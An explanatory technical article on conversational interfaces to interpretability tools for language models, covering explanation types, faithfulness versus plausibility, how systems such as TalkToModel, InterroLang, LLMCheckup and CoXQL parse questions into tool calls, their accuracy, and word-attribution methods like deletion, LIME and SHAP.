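# Conversational interfaces to interpretability tools for language models

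## What these interfaces are and what they combine

A conversational explanation interface is a chat program that answers questions about a machine-learning model's predictions. The user types a question in ordinary language, and the interface runs an interpretability tool (software that probes how a model arrives at its outputs) and replies with the result. Researchers call this work conversational explainable AI, or ConvXAI. The model whose predictions the user asks about is the *explained model*. It may also run the chat, but often it does not.

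In an invented example, a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts text into positive and negative, is given the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and predicts positive with probability 0.90. A user opens the chat and asks which words mattered most. The reply lists "superb" as the strongest push towards positive and "thin" as a push towards negative. The user then asks what edit would flip the prediction, and the interface replies that changing "superb" to "dull" makes it negative. When the user asks for similar reviews, the interface returns "A thin story, superbly acted" from the dataset, labelled positive. Finally, the user asks "Why is it positive, in plain words?" and the interface answers that the reviewer criticises the plot but praises the acting more strongly.

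All four replies sound reasonable. They come from different tools, though, and do not deserve the same degree of belief.

### Four kinds of explanation

The ranking of words is a *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the prediction. In text the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the attribution for an input of n tokens as a list of real numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ estimates the importance of token i. These scores indicate which words mattered, but Sun points out that separate scores cannot show tokens acting together. In the film review, for example, "but" may matter only because it sets "thin" against "superb".

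Swapping "superb" for "dull" gives a *counterfactual*, a version of the input edited as little as possible to change the prediction. Adversarial examples are similar, but their edits are meant to cause the model to make a mistake. *Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022) illustrates both with another film review, "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". Changing "best" to "worst" and "unpredictable" to "predictable" makes the review negative, so the model should now predict negative. Changing "best" to "finest" keeps the meaning the same, so if the prediction flips, the model has made an error.

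*Similarity search* retrieves the dataset examples whose vector representations (lists of numbers that encode a text) are closest to the input's. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) included it as a substitute for influence functions, which estimate which training examples shaped a prediction but require a lot of computation. Similar examples don't by themselves explain a prediction, because two reviews can closely resemble each other without one having affected how the model treats the other.

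The sentence about praise and criticism is a *rationale*, a free-text justification of the prediction. If the model that made the prediction also writes the rationale, it is a *self-explanation*. An ordinary sentiment classifier outputs only labels and probabilities, so another model has to read the review and the label and write the rationale. In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus and colleagues did this for their classifiers first with GPT-Neo, a small language model, and then with Dolly, which they prompted with sample rationales from ChatGPT.

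### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people easily confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the prediction, and *plausibility* is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

Suppose most of the training reviews that mention acting were favourable, and the classifier learned to rely on the word "acting" itself. The rationale about praise outweighing criticism would then be very plausible but wrong about the model. An attribution that gave "acting" the top score and "superb" almost nothing would be faithful, though most readers would take it for a bug. One way to check is to replace "superb" with "dreadful" and run the classifier again. If the prediction stays clearly positive, the classifier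 was not relying on the praise.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, however carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also do not accept a user's better performance as proof. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output. The worst case they describe is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Because every explanation simplifies, they would rather measure faithfulness by degrees, for a particular model, task or region of inputs, than require it to be perfect.

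*From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper on self-explanations, points out that an explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong, because it accurately reflects the model's faulty reasoning. Sun treats usefulness as a separate quality, which depends on whether the explanation helps people do what they came to do.

Chat makes it easier to produce plausible explanations. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a traveller who asks a chat assistant why it recommended a destination. The assistant mentions his child and his liking for the outdoors, both of which he had brought up earlier. He cannot tell whether those facts shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant made them into a reason afterwards.

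### The common design

Most of these interfaces have four parts, though their designers draw the boundaries in different places.

*Language understanding* turns the question into a *parse*, a structured command that names an operation (one action the interface can run) and its settings. For "which words mattered most?" the parse might amount to "attribute, this review, top two tokens". In *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), a system for generative language models, a question about why the model made its prediction on item 26 becomes "filter id 26 and rationalize". Language understanding also has to work out what "it" or "this sample" refers to, which InterroLang does by storing earlier operations and item numbers. Systems vary a good deal in how they parse questions and how often they do so correctly.

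*Execution* runs the operation on the explained model or the dataset. At this step, the system may make choices that the user never notices. TalkToModel, which explains models of tabular data (rows of numbers and categories, such as a patient's age and glucose level), runs many explanations and keeps the one that most closely matches the model's behaviour. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022, *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*) designed it this way so that users would not have to pick a method. InterroLang uses only one method, Integrated Gradients, and computes many scores in advance to save time.

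The *response* presents the tool's output in words. Earlier systems mostly fill in templates, which read stiffly but leave little room for claims that the tool did not return. The *chat window* is the part users see. In LLMCheckup, it comes with a dataset viewer, sample questions, suggested follow-ups and a box where users can enter their own text, so the film review doesn't have to come from a dataset.

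In a newer design, one tool-calling language model, which can issue commands to outside software, both interprets the user's questions and writes the replies. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model first determines whether the question needs a tool. If it does, the model selects a function and extracts the arguments. If an argument is missing, it searches the earlier dialogue and then asks the user. Once it has the arguments, it runs the function and writes a reply from the result. If the model determines that no tool is needed, it answers from its own knowledge, so the reply is not based on any measurement of the model being explained.

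Nguyen and colleagues keep the chat layer strictly separate from the explanation tools, so a developer can replace one without changing the other. Better conversation therefore cannot make an unfaithful attribution faithful. They report a "response-to-tool faithfulness", but this measures only whether the reply preserves the tool's output. A reply could score perfectly by accurately relaying a misleading explanation.

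### Tools that need the weights and tools that need only outputs

Some tools read a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, or the intermediate values the model computes from them. Others only give the model text and examine its output. Feature attribution and similarity search can be done either way, while counterfactuals and rationales can be produced without the weights.

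| Kind of explanation | With the weights | With outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Compute gradients (how sensitive the output is to each token) or read attention values | Delete or replace words and rerun the model |
| Similarity search | Compare vectors from inside the explained model | Compare vectors from a separate encoder, given a dataset |
| Counterfactual | Not required | Propose an edit and rerun the model |
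| Rationale | Not required | Prompt a model to write one |

In the second version of similarity search, InterroLang takes its vectors from a separate sentence encoder, so its neighbours are texts that the encoder places close together. But the classifier being explained may represent those texts quite differently.

Companies that sell access to closed models keep the weights on their own servers. Customers send text through an API and get text back, so they can't compute gradients, view attention maps or run similarity searches in the model's own vector space. In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus and colleagues did not use ChatGPT as the model to be explained because most interpretability methods need gradients, parameters or training data. LLMCheckup also ships with only open-weight models.

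The remaining method is to edit the prompt and rerun the model, which works best if the API returns probabilities. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measures the effect of deleting part of a prompt by the change in log-odds, the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers. For the film review, the log-odds start at ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. If a deletion lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.60, an API that returned only that word would not show the change.

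Not all models expose these numbers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models give values for the 20 most likely tokens. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions a fallback of sampling the same prompt many times and counting the answers. This is slower and gives only an estimate.

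Another way to study a closed model is to use an open model's weights. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes the closed model's fixed output and has a smaller open model score which input tokens made that output likely. These scores describe the open model and may not hold for the closed one.

Access to a model's weights is not always an advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to predict whether a given prompt edit would change another model's behaviour. It did no better when it could call tools that translate internal activations into readable descriptions than when it had only the transcript. The researchers note that anyone who can run the model could try the edit instead. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models that had been trained to hide something, so the result concerns everyday behaviour and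 this type of question.

### From dashboards to agents

Interpretability tools existed before conversational interfaces to them. In August 2020 a Google team released the Language Interpretability Tool, a browser program with panels for attribution heat maps, counterfactual generation and similarity search. In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) work through a case much like the film review above. A sentiment model correctly rates "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative, and the heat map marks "not" and "ultimate" as important. To check, they delete "not" by hand and get a strongly positive prediction. They then replace "ultimate" with "worst" in the original sentence, and the prediction becomes mildly positive.

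The Python package explainerdashboard, which builds similar web pages around tabular models, came out two months later. Its launch post, *Introducing explainerdashboard* (2020), presented it as a tool for managers and regulators, who would not want to learn Python. Slack and colleagues objected that point-and-click tools still require expertise, because users must know which explanation to run, and that such tools cannot handle arbitrary follow-up questions.

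*Mediators* (June 2022) proposed a chat agent for explaining language models but did not include a working system. It matched typical user questions to types of explanation and sketched the modules the agent would need, including one to track what the user already knows. The agent would give one short explanation per turn to avoid overwhelming users. It would offer several kinds side by side, with attributions and rationales to suggest a hypothesis about the model and counterfactuals to test it.

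TalkToModel appeared as a preprint in July 2022 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* a year later. Earlier prototypes covered particular explanations or classes of model. TalkToModel let users converse about any tabular dataset and classifier, filter the data by group ("patients older than 30"), change a feature and ask about the model's mistakes, all in one command language.

InterroLang extended the design to text in October 2023. It explained classifiers that detect hate speech, answer yes/no questions and identify the function of an utterance in a dialogue, and it added operations specific to language, such as free-text rationales. It still used separate models for parsing and explaining. In January 2024, LLMCheckup used a single generative model to parse the request, make the prediction, explain it and reply. The chat could then include self-explanations in the strict sense, alongside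 attribution methods that read the same model's weights.

From 2025, tool-calling agents became the dominant design, and several of them returned to tabular data. *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) drafts a plan that combines several tools, keeps the user involved, and can generate a new tool as it runs. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead examines language models. Users upload a model, and a router passes each question to a specialised agent, such as one that draws attention maps or one that scores bias.

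*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a chat interface that explains models of energy use and heart disease. Before it runs anything, the chat model must state what it is about to do in a required field, so users can see whether it has misread their question. SimXAI (October 2026) is a layer that developers can add to existing explanation tools. Its 11 functions are based on a question bank that earlier researchers built from interviews with practitioners, and they cover questions such as "why?", "why not?" and "what could change without altering the prediction?".

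## Turning a user's question into a tool call

Users can type any question they like, but an interface can run only the operations its developers gave it. The parser turns each question into a command the interface can run. To design the parser, developers first choose which questions it should recognise.

### Which questions to support

*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports half-hour interviews with 26 people who already work with explanations. Fourteen were doctors who also do research, and twelve were policy researchers who study financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 used feature-attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. Eleven said they understood how LIME works, and nobody understood the details of any other method.

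Most of the participants' complaints were about getting a single explanation that they couldn't reply to. Twenty-four disliked being unable to follow up, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was. When the researchers asked what a dialogue system should do, 24 wanted it to spare them from learning commands, 24 wanted it to state the accuracy of its explanations, and 23 wanted it to remember context. Only 17 wanted it to choose the explanation method for them.

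These interviews are evidence of demand, since the people interviewed were describing a system they hoped for. Three of the researchers also built TalkToModel, the interface for tabular models, which chooses the method. Their published sample conversation gives a confidence interval for one feature's rank but no estimate of how faithful the ranking is, so it does not meet one of the interviewees' two most common wishes.

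Another approach is to collect users' typical questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drafted a bank of common questions about AI systems, used it in interviews with 20 designers of AI products, and then extended it. They started from what existing algorithms could explain, so the bank favours questions that existing tools can answer. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, added a guide that matches typical questions to explanation techniques, so that a designer can start with the user's question and use it to choose a method.

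Slack and colleagues used the question bank to check TalkToModel. They took 31 of its questions, leaving out social ones such as what results other people get with the model, and judged that their command language could express 30. Having a command for a question doesn't guarantee a good answer, and some of the matches are loose. "What kind of output does the system give?" maps to a general overview of the system. Questions about when the model is likely to err and what kind of mistakes it makes both map to the same command. For "Why is this instance not predicted to be Q?", TalkToModel returns feature importances for class Q, which a user may not accept as an answer.

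*CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of questions paired with their correct parses, has the broadest list of intents for language models, defining 31 things a user might want done. Twenty-three are operations such as attribution, counterfactuals and similarity search, and eight are filters and logical connectives. Five of the operations were not available in any existing system, including finding the most influential training examples and making the model unlearn one. *CoXQL* leaves out analyses of attention heads and circuits (groups of components inside a model that work together) because those need pictures more than text.

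### Building a grammar from the dataset

TalkToModel's parser is the fullest example of the older design. It starts from a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines every legal command, including the operations, the arguments each one takes and the ways they combine. Feature names differ between datasets, so the system rewrites part of the grammar for each new dataset. If a dataset has only the columns "age" and "income", the grammar accepts only those two words where a command needs a feature.

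The parser needs examples of questions paired with commands, which don't exist for a new dataset. Slack and colleagues wrote templates for these pairs, with blanks to fill in. A question template might read "how important is [feature] for people over [age]?", with matching blanks in its command. TalkToModel fills the blanks with names and values from the dataset, which typically gives 20,000 to 40,000 pairs. It then uses the pairs to fine-tune T5, a language model that turns one text into another.

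A fine-tuned model can still write a command that doesn't exist. *Guided decoding* prevents this. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Before each token is chosen, the system sets the probability of every token that can't legally come next to zero. Suppose the command so far is `topk`, which must have a number after it, and the model gives "most" a probability of 0.5, "3" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.2. Guided decoding removes "most", and the model writes "3".

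Every command produced this way will run, but it may still be the wrong command, because the grammar contains no information about what the user meant.

To test the parser, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions with correct parses for each of three tabular datasets, on credit risk, reoffending and diabetes. Crowd workers reworded each question eight times, and the team removed rewordings that changed the original meaning. They scored the parser by *exact match*, which counts a parse only if it is identical to the correct one. The largest T5 model scored 63.5% on credit, 66.4% on reoffending and 76.8% on diabetes. A baseline that copied the parse of the most similar training question scored between 8.4% and 21.9%.

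The averages include both familiar and unfamiliar commands, and accuracy differed greatly between the two. T5-Large scored 74.6 to 84.4% when the training pairs contained a command with the same structure. On commands that combined operations in new ways, it scored 44.6% for credit, 24.1% for reoffending and 51.2% for diabetes. Users who put two or three requests into one sentence are therefore more likely to get something they did not ask for.

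InterroLang used a simpler parser, for which Feldhus and colleagues trained two adapters, small add-on modules for the language model BERT. One picks the operation, and the other labels the *slots*, the details that an operation needs, such as an item number or a metric. On questions that participants typed in a user study, this parser scored 79.3% for the yes/no question task, 84.3% for hate speech and 83.9% for dialogue acts. GPT-Neo, a model about 25 times larger that worked from 20 examples in its prompt, scored 67 to 73%. Participants could edit ready-made questions, which may have made their wording easier to parse.

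### Asking the model twice

LLMCheckup uses a single language model without fine-tuning, which takes time. The model instead learns the commands from examples in its prompt. Because the prompt has limited room, the usual method is to include the examples whose questions most resemble the user's. If none of them uses the right operation, that operation may not appear in the prompt at all.

In LLMCheckup, Wang and colleagues replaced this with *multi-prompt parsing*, which has two stages:

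1. The model sees every operation in a simplified form, without details, and names the one the user wants. For "What are the feature attributions for ID 42 based on the integrated gradients?" it should answer `nlpattribute`, the attribution command.
2. The system sends a second prompt with two to seven examples of that operation only, and the model fills in the details: `filter id 42 and nlpattribute integrated_gradient`.

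The system checks the model's output after generation because no grammar restricts it. If the model names an operation that doesn't exist, the system substitutes the one whose text embedding is closest. If the model writes an item number that was not in the question, the system deletes the number.

On 119 handwritten questions, multi-prompt parsing raised Llama2-7B from 64.7% to 82.4% exact match, and the other four models also improved. Each model's headline figure is the better score from two limits on output length, both tried on the same 119 questions, so it slightly overstates accuracy. Llama2-7B still scored 74.8% with the worse limit, so the choice of limit does not account for the gain.

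The result reversed on CoXQL's test questions, where Llama3-70B scored 83.2% with guided decoding and 68.1% with multi-prompt parsing. Of the seven models tested, four scored lower with multi-prompt parsing than with guided decoding, two scored the same and one scored higher.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to slots, because a model without a grammar tends to write too many of them. When a user asks for a performance score, for example, the model may list several metrics where the command takes one. CoXQL deliberately contains more questions about operations with extra slots than about other operations, because they are harder. The breakdown by category fits this explanation. Llama3-70B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 100 to 8 on requests about the model's overall performance and mistakes, where the slots matter, but rose from 75.8 to 96.8 on questions about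 the system, the data and the model.

That explains where multi-prompt parsing lost ground, but it is only part of the reversal. Three models took both tests, and for them the larger change was that guided decoding got better:

| Model | Guided decoding: LLMCheckup → CoXQL | Multi-prompt: LLMCheckup → CoXQL |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 47.4% → 59.3% | 64.2% → 59.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 51.7% → 79.7% | 75.9% → 74.3% |
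| Mistral-7B | 55.9% → 78.8% | 84.9% → 78.8% |

One likely reason is that CoXQL has many examples (1,179 pairs), so those most similar to a question are more likely to include the right operation. The two tests also used different questions. Neither ranking of the methods would necessarily hold for a new interface with its own operations.

*CoXQL* addressed this by keeping the two stages and adding *template checks*, which compare the finished parse with the expected form of the command and with the user's words. The checks raised Llama3-70B's score to 93.8%, the best in the study, and every model did better with them than with either earlier method.

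### A request that no model parsed

In CoXQL, the correct parse of the request "Top 3 important features for id 3!" is `filter id 3 and nlpattribute topk 3 default`. It contains an item number, an operation, the number of features to return and an attribution method, and exact match counts the parse as an error if any of these is wrong. The user named no method, so the last slot should be `default`.

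Wang and colleagues ran this request through seven models with three parsing methods. All 21 parses were wrong.

| Parsing method | Models | Number of features (should be 3) | Attribution method (should be default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided decoding | Falcon, Pythia, Mistral, sqlcoder | 3 | LIME: wrong |
| Guided decoding | CodeQwen, both Llama 3 models | 3 | attention: wrong |
| Multi-prompt | Mistral, CodeQwen, sqlcoder, Llama3-8B | all: wrong | default |
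| Multi-prompt | Falcon | all: wrong | attention: wrong |
| Multi-prompt | Pythia | number missing | input × gradient: wrong |
| Multi-prompt | Llama3-70B | "all" in place of a number | missing |
| Multi-prompt with template checks | all seven | all: wrong | default |

Every parse had the right item and operation, so the models got the main request right. With guided decoding, they kept the "3" but specified a method the user had not asked for. With template checks, all seven produced the same legal command, which would return every feature instead of three.

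Exact match counts both errors as failures, but they would affect a user very differently. A user who gets all the scores can still pick out the top three, while one who gets the top three by attention weights may see different words from those the default method would have ranked highest, and has no reason to suspect it.

Whether a parse counts as correct depends on conventions that a user could dispute. In CoXQL, the correct parse for "What are the most frequent keywords in the data?" returns one keyword, although the user asked for several. When the CoXQL team used ChatGPT to reword their training questions and told it not to change the parses, it sometimes changed "all" to "top 1", and the team had to reverse those changes.

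### Exact match and what users experience

The published scores come from different questions, commands and models, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| System | Test questions | Parser | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel (tabular) | 146–200 per dataset, reworded by crowd workers | T5-Large, fine-tuned | 63.5–76.8% |
| InterroLang (text) | Typed by user-study participants | BERT with adapters | 79.3–84.3% |
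| LLMCheckup (text) | 119, handwritten | Llama2-7B, guided decoding | 64.7% |
| | | Llama2-7B, multi-prompt | 82.4% |
| CoXQL (text) | 112, handwritten | Llama3-70B, guided decoding | 83.2% |
| | | Llama3-70B, multi-prompt | 68.1% |
| | | Llama3-70B, multi-prompt with template checks | 93.8% |

TalkToModel's user study seems to contradict its row in the table. Participants used the diabetes model and the T5-Large parser, which had failed to match the correct parse for nearly a quarter of the test questions. Yet Slack and colleagues reported that the system failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 utterances, mostly requests for elaboration such as "more description".

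The questions partly explain the difference. The test set included deliberately awkward combinations of requests, while the study's tasks were simpler, such as determining whether glucose matters more than age for one patient. Participants could also rephrase a question if they got an odd reply.

The two numbers also count different things. An utterance is unresolved if the system can't turn it into an answer. With guided decoding, almost every utterance becomes a command that runs, even when the system misreads it, so the figure of 6 in 1,000 doesn't include misread questions that still got an answer. The participants answered most of their tasks correctly, so misreadings can't have misled them very often.

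### "This one" and "what about them?"

All the parsers described so far read one message at a time, but people in conversation leave out things they have already mentioned. TalkToModel handles this with two commands in its grammar. `previous_filter` retrieves the last group of data discussed, and `previous_operation` retrieves the last thing the user asked for.

Suppose a user asks for predictions on patients older than 30 and then asks "What if they were twenty years older?" The parser writes `previous_filter` in place of "they", and the system looks up the earlier filter, patients over 30. If the earlier command also used `previous_filter`, the system keeps going back until it finds an actual condition. For a question that only changes the group, such as "and for people over 60?", the parser writes `previous_operation` instead.

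Feldhus and colleagues used a simpler rule in InterroLang. When a message contains "this sample" or "it", the system takes the item number mentioned most recently. This works while the user is discussing one text. In the earlier film-review conversation, the user asked for similar reviews and then asked "Why is it positive?" Both the original review and the one the search returned are positive, so the rule could pick the wrong one and still produce a plausible explanation.

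A tool-calling model reads the whole conversation and works out for itself what the user is referring to. In a test question for Explainability Assistant, the chat interface for energy models, the user types "Show id 38" and then asks "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The correct response is two function calls, one for the prediction and one for a counterfactual, both with the number 38. Nguyen and colleagues argue that fixed commands such as `previous_filter` handle only some of the ways people refer back. People judged that their own system, SimXAI, used the context properly in 91% of its replies to questions that depended on earlier turns in a sentiment conversation, and in 95% in a heart-rate one. Those questions came from eight synthetic dialogues, so the figures are rough.

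Sometimes the conversation doesn't contain the missing detail, and the system has to ask. If InterroLang's parser gives several operations very high scores, InterroLang asks the user which one they meant. If the operation is clear but a required slot is empty, it asks for the value: "Could you please specify for which instance I should provide a counterfactual?" For optional slots, it uses a default.

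SimXAI asks the user for clarification only when an argument is missing and the dialogue doesn't supply it. It therefore detects a missing item number but not a doubtful choice of function, because a wrong function with complete arguments passes the check.

Asking users for clarification too often would spoil the convenience that the practitioners wanted. A sensible rule is to ask when a wrong guess would change the answer and the user couldn't tell from the reply. Under this rule, the system can choose a default attribution method without asking only if the reply names the method.

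### Agents that choose their own tools

Grammars, synthetic pairs and two-stage prompts were mostly ways to get reliable commands from weak language models. With newer models, a developer writes a short specification of each function's name, arguments and return value, and the model chooses which function to call. Krjutškov and colleagues moved Explainability Assistant from energy forecasts to heart disease by rewriting the specifications, without retraining.

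In *KnowThyself* (November 2025), the language model Gemma3-27B acts as an orchestrator and first rewrites the user's question. A router then turns the rewritten question into a vector, compares it with vectors for the descriptions of four agents, and picks the agent with the closest description. One agent handles attention maps, one handles bias, one examines activations layer by layer, and one answers from the research literature. The orchestrator then explains the chosen agent's result.

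The routing step uses the same idea as the baseline that copied the parse of the most similar question. That baseline did poorly everywhere it was tested, scoring at most 44% on CoXQL. The router may still do well, because choosing among four agents is far easier than reproducing a full command. But Prasai and colleagues report no routing accuracy, and they list better routing between overlapping tasks as future work.

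Their main example also shows an alternative to asking a clarifying question. A user asks how the model attends to the word "she" in a sentence but supplies no sentence, so the orchestrator makes one up: "Maria went to the library because she needed a book." That is reasonable for a demonstration, but if the user had a particular sentence in mind, the attention map would describe the model's behaviour on a sentence that another model invented.

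ECHO, also from 2025, can write new tools as it runs, so it is not limited to a fixed list of operations. These tools rule out the usual way of testing a parser, which is to compare its output with a correct command, because no such command exists before the user makes the request. ECHO keeps the user involved as it works, which gives them a chance to object.

A related system examines the inside of a language model instead of a single prediction. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a supervisor that receives requests in plain language. For example, it sends "find features selective for Spanish text" to an agent that searches for patterns of internal activity, and "refine the hypothesis for feature 1432" to another agent that tests what a given pattern responds to. Users can call the agents in any order.

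### How accurate tool calling is now

Krjutškov and colleagues tested four recent models on two sets of 100 questions about an energy model, scoring the full call by exact match. Gemini-2.5-Flash got 94% and 93%, and Gemini-2.0-Flash got 88% and 91%. GPT-5-mini got 74% and 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B got 78% and 74%, close to what T5-Large had achieved on the diabetes data in 2022. The team presents the 94% as an advance on TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the questions are different, and language models drafted 80 of the 100 questions in each new set, which people then corrected. The choice of model changed accuracy by up to 20 points, so switching to function calling does not by itself produce an accurate parser.

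SimXAI uses a model of only 8 billion parameters and scores from 86% on single questions to 96% on one set of long dialogues. Nguyen and colleagues count a parse as correct if it names the right function, whatever the arguments are. Although many of their single questions come from CoXQL, the 86% can't be compared with Llama3-70B's 93.8%, which required every slot to be right. For example, in "Top 3 important features for id 3!", the details that all seven models in CoXQL got wrong would not affect SimXAI's score, because its function for explaining a prediction takes an instance and a label but has no argument for the number of features or the method. The long-dialogue sets are also small, with 40 and 31 questions, so one question changes the score by about three percentage points.

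The most realistic figure comes from people using a live system. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a chat guide, built on GPT-5.1, for people who read more into an explanation than it supports. The guide's 103 users typed 1,251 questions. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found that the model had picked an appropriate tool for 83% of them, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The check again covered only the choice of tool.

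General tests of function calling, which don't involve explanations, help show where the errors come from. Several use the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Some failures are only a matter of format. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), GPT-5.4 matched 5.7% of the expected calls on BFCL when given no examples, because its output did not follow the required form, and 61.6% when given three. A developer can fix this kind of failure quickly, and the earlier parsers were designed to avoid it.

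Unwarranted tool calls are harder to fix. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) tested seven models on 223 pairs of BFCL turns in which the benchmark withholds either a function or a value that the request needs. The models decided correctly whether to act 70 to 82% of the time when a value was missing and 66 to 80% of the time when a function was missing. This ability was almost unrelated to a model's official BFCL score (rank correlation −0.11), though seven models are too few to establish the relationship. A developer who picks the top model on the leaderboard may therefore get one that guesses an item number when it should ask the user for it.

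The same model can also give different results on different days. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) ran small open models twice through 800 BFCL conversations under conditions that should have made no difference. Between 22 and 147 conversations changed from pass to fail or the reverse, even with random sampling almost completely off. A gap of two or three points between parsers therefore means little after a single run. A user who repeats a question may also get a different tool call. This was even more likely in Explanation Navigator, which chose tools with random sampling on.

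OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and the newest ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. The remaining errors will be harder to spot, because a capable model rarely produces a call that crashes.

### The right answer to a different question

A parser can fail visibly, with an error message or an irrelevant reply, and the user loses a few seconds rephrasing the question. The worst failure goes unnoticed. For example, a user who suspects that the film-review classifier relies on the word "acting" asks how often it is wrong on reviews containing that word. The parser drops the condition, and the interface replies that the classifier is wrong on 8% of reviews. That figure is correct for the whole dataset, but the user takes it as the figure for reviews containing "acting" and abandons the suspicion.

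If the parser misunderstands a question but produces a valid command, nothing later in the system will catch the mistake, because the tool runs properly and the reply reports its output accurately. Some methods that make parsers more dependable also make this failure more likely. With guided decoding, a misunderstanding that might have caused a crash produces a valid command instead, and LLMCheckup replaces an unrecognised operation with the nearest one it has.

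The standard remedy is to state in the reply what the system ran. TalkToModel's replies begin with the condition, as in "On data with age greater than 30.0, the model predicts", so a user who had asked about patients over 60 could see the mistake. The reply also needs to restate the operation. In one of TalkToModel's published exchanges, the user asks which two features are more important than body-mass index for a group of patients, and the reply lists the "top 2 most important features". The two requests have the same answer here because body-mass index ranks about third. If it had ranked second, the list would have included it, and the words "top 2" would have been the only sign that the system had answered a different question.

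A restatement helps most when the system builds it from the command that ran. In Explainability Assistant, the language model writes the required statement of its plan itself, alongside a list of the functions it will call. The statement is separate from the call, so the model could describe one thing and call another. The list of functions is safer to check, if the user can read it.

The interface also needs to spell out defaults. For CoXQL's request, "top 3 features for item 3, by Integrated Gradients" would let an expert notice an unexpected choice, whereas ending with "default method" would not show the user what produced the ranking. For longer investigations, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system logs every prompt, measurement and intervention, so that someone else can later check which experiment a conclusion came from.

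All of this relies on users reading and understanding the restatement. Krjutškov and colleagues tested their interface with three energy specialists and measured how accurately the specialists completed the tasks and how they rated the system. The researchers did not insert a wrong parse to see whether the specialists would notice it.

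## Scoring which words mattered

When a user asks which words mattered most, the interface computes a score for each word. LLMCheckup can do this with LIME, input × gradient, Integrated Gradients or attention weights. TalkToModel, which works on tabular data, uses LIME and SHAP. Each method returns one number per word or feature, but the numbers measure different things, so the choice of method affects which words rank highest.

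### Removing words

The simplest method is *deletion*, also known as occlusion. The interface removes one word, runs the model again and subtracts. For a word w in a text x,

a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w),

where f is the model's output, here the probability of "positive".

In the running example, the classifier gives "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a probability of 0.90. Suppose that deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.35 and deleting "thin" raises it to 0.96. The scores are then:

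- "superb": 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55
- "thin": 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06

A positive score means that the word pushed the prediction towards "positive", and a negative score means that it pushed the other way.

The choice of scale changes how large the effects are relative to each other. In log-odds, "superb" scores 2.82 and "thin" scores −0.98, so the effect of "superb" is less than three times that of "thin", compared with about nine times in probability. The scale can also change the ranking. If deleting "acting" lowered the probability to 0.83, "acting" would have a larger effect than "thin" in probability (0.07 against 0.06) but a smaller one in log-odds (0.61 against 0.98). A user who asked for the top two words would then get "superb" and "acting" in probability, but "superb" and "thin" in log-odds.

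Deletion removes one word at a time, so it can miss words that work together. LIME removes many random sets of words, records the prediction for each shortened text and fits a linear regression to the results, giving more weight to texts close to the original. The regression coefficients are the scores. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) note in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* that the standard Python package makes 5,000 shortened versions of each text. When they explained ChatGPT's predictions, they cut this to an average of 183, and each explanation still took about 20 minutes.

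SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It considers every order in which the words could be added, one by one, to an empty text. A word's score is the average change in the output when it is added. The scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty one. The nine words of the film review form only 512 sets, so a computer could try them all. Each extra word doubles that number, so in practice SHAP works from a sample.

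All three methods need a rule for handling a missing word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, describes several. The interface can fill the gap with a fixed placeholder, a random value from the data, or a value that fits the remaining words. The last two give the same result only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. In "The plot is ___ but the acting is superb", most words that fit the gap are negative. Replacing "thin" with "dull" or "slow" would barely change the prediction, so "thin" would score close to zero, compared with −0.06 when it was deleted.

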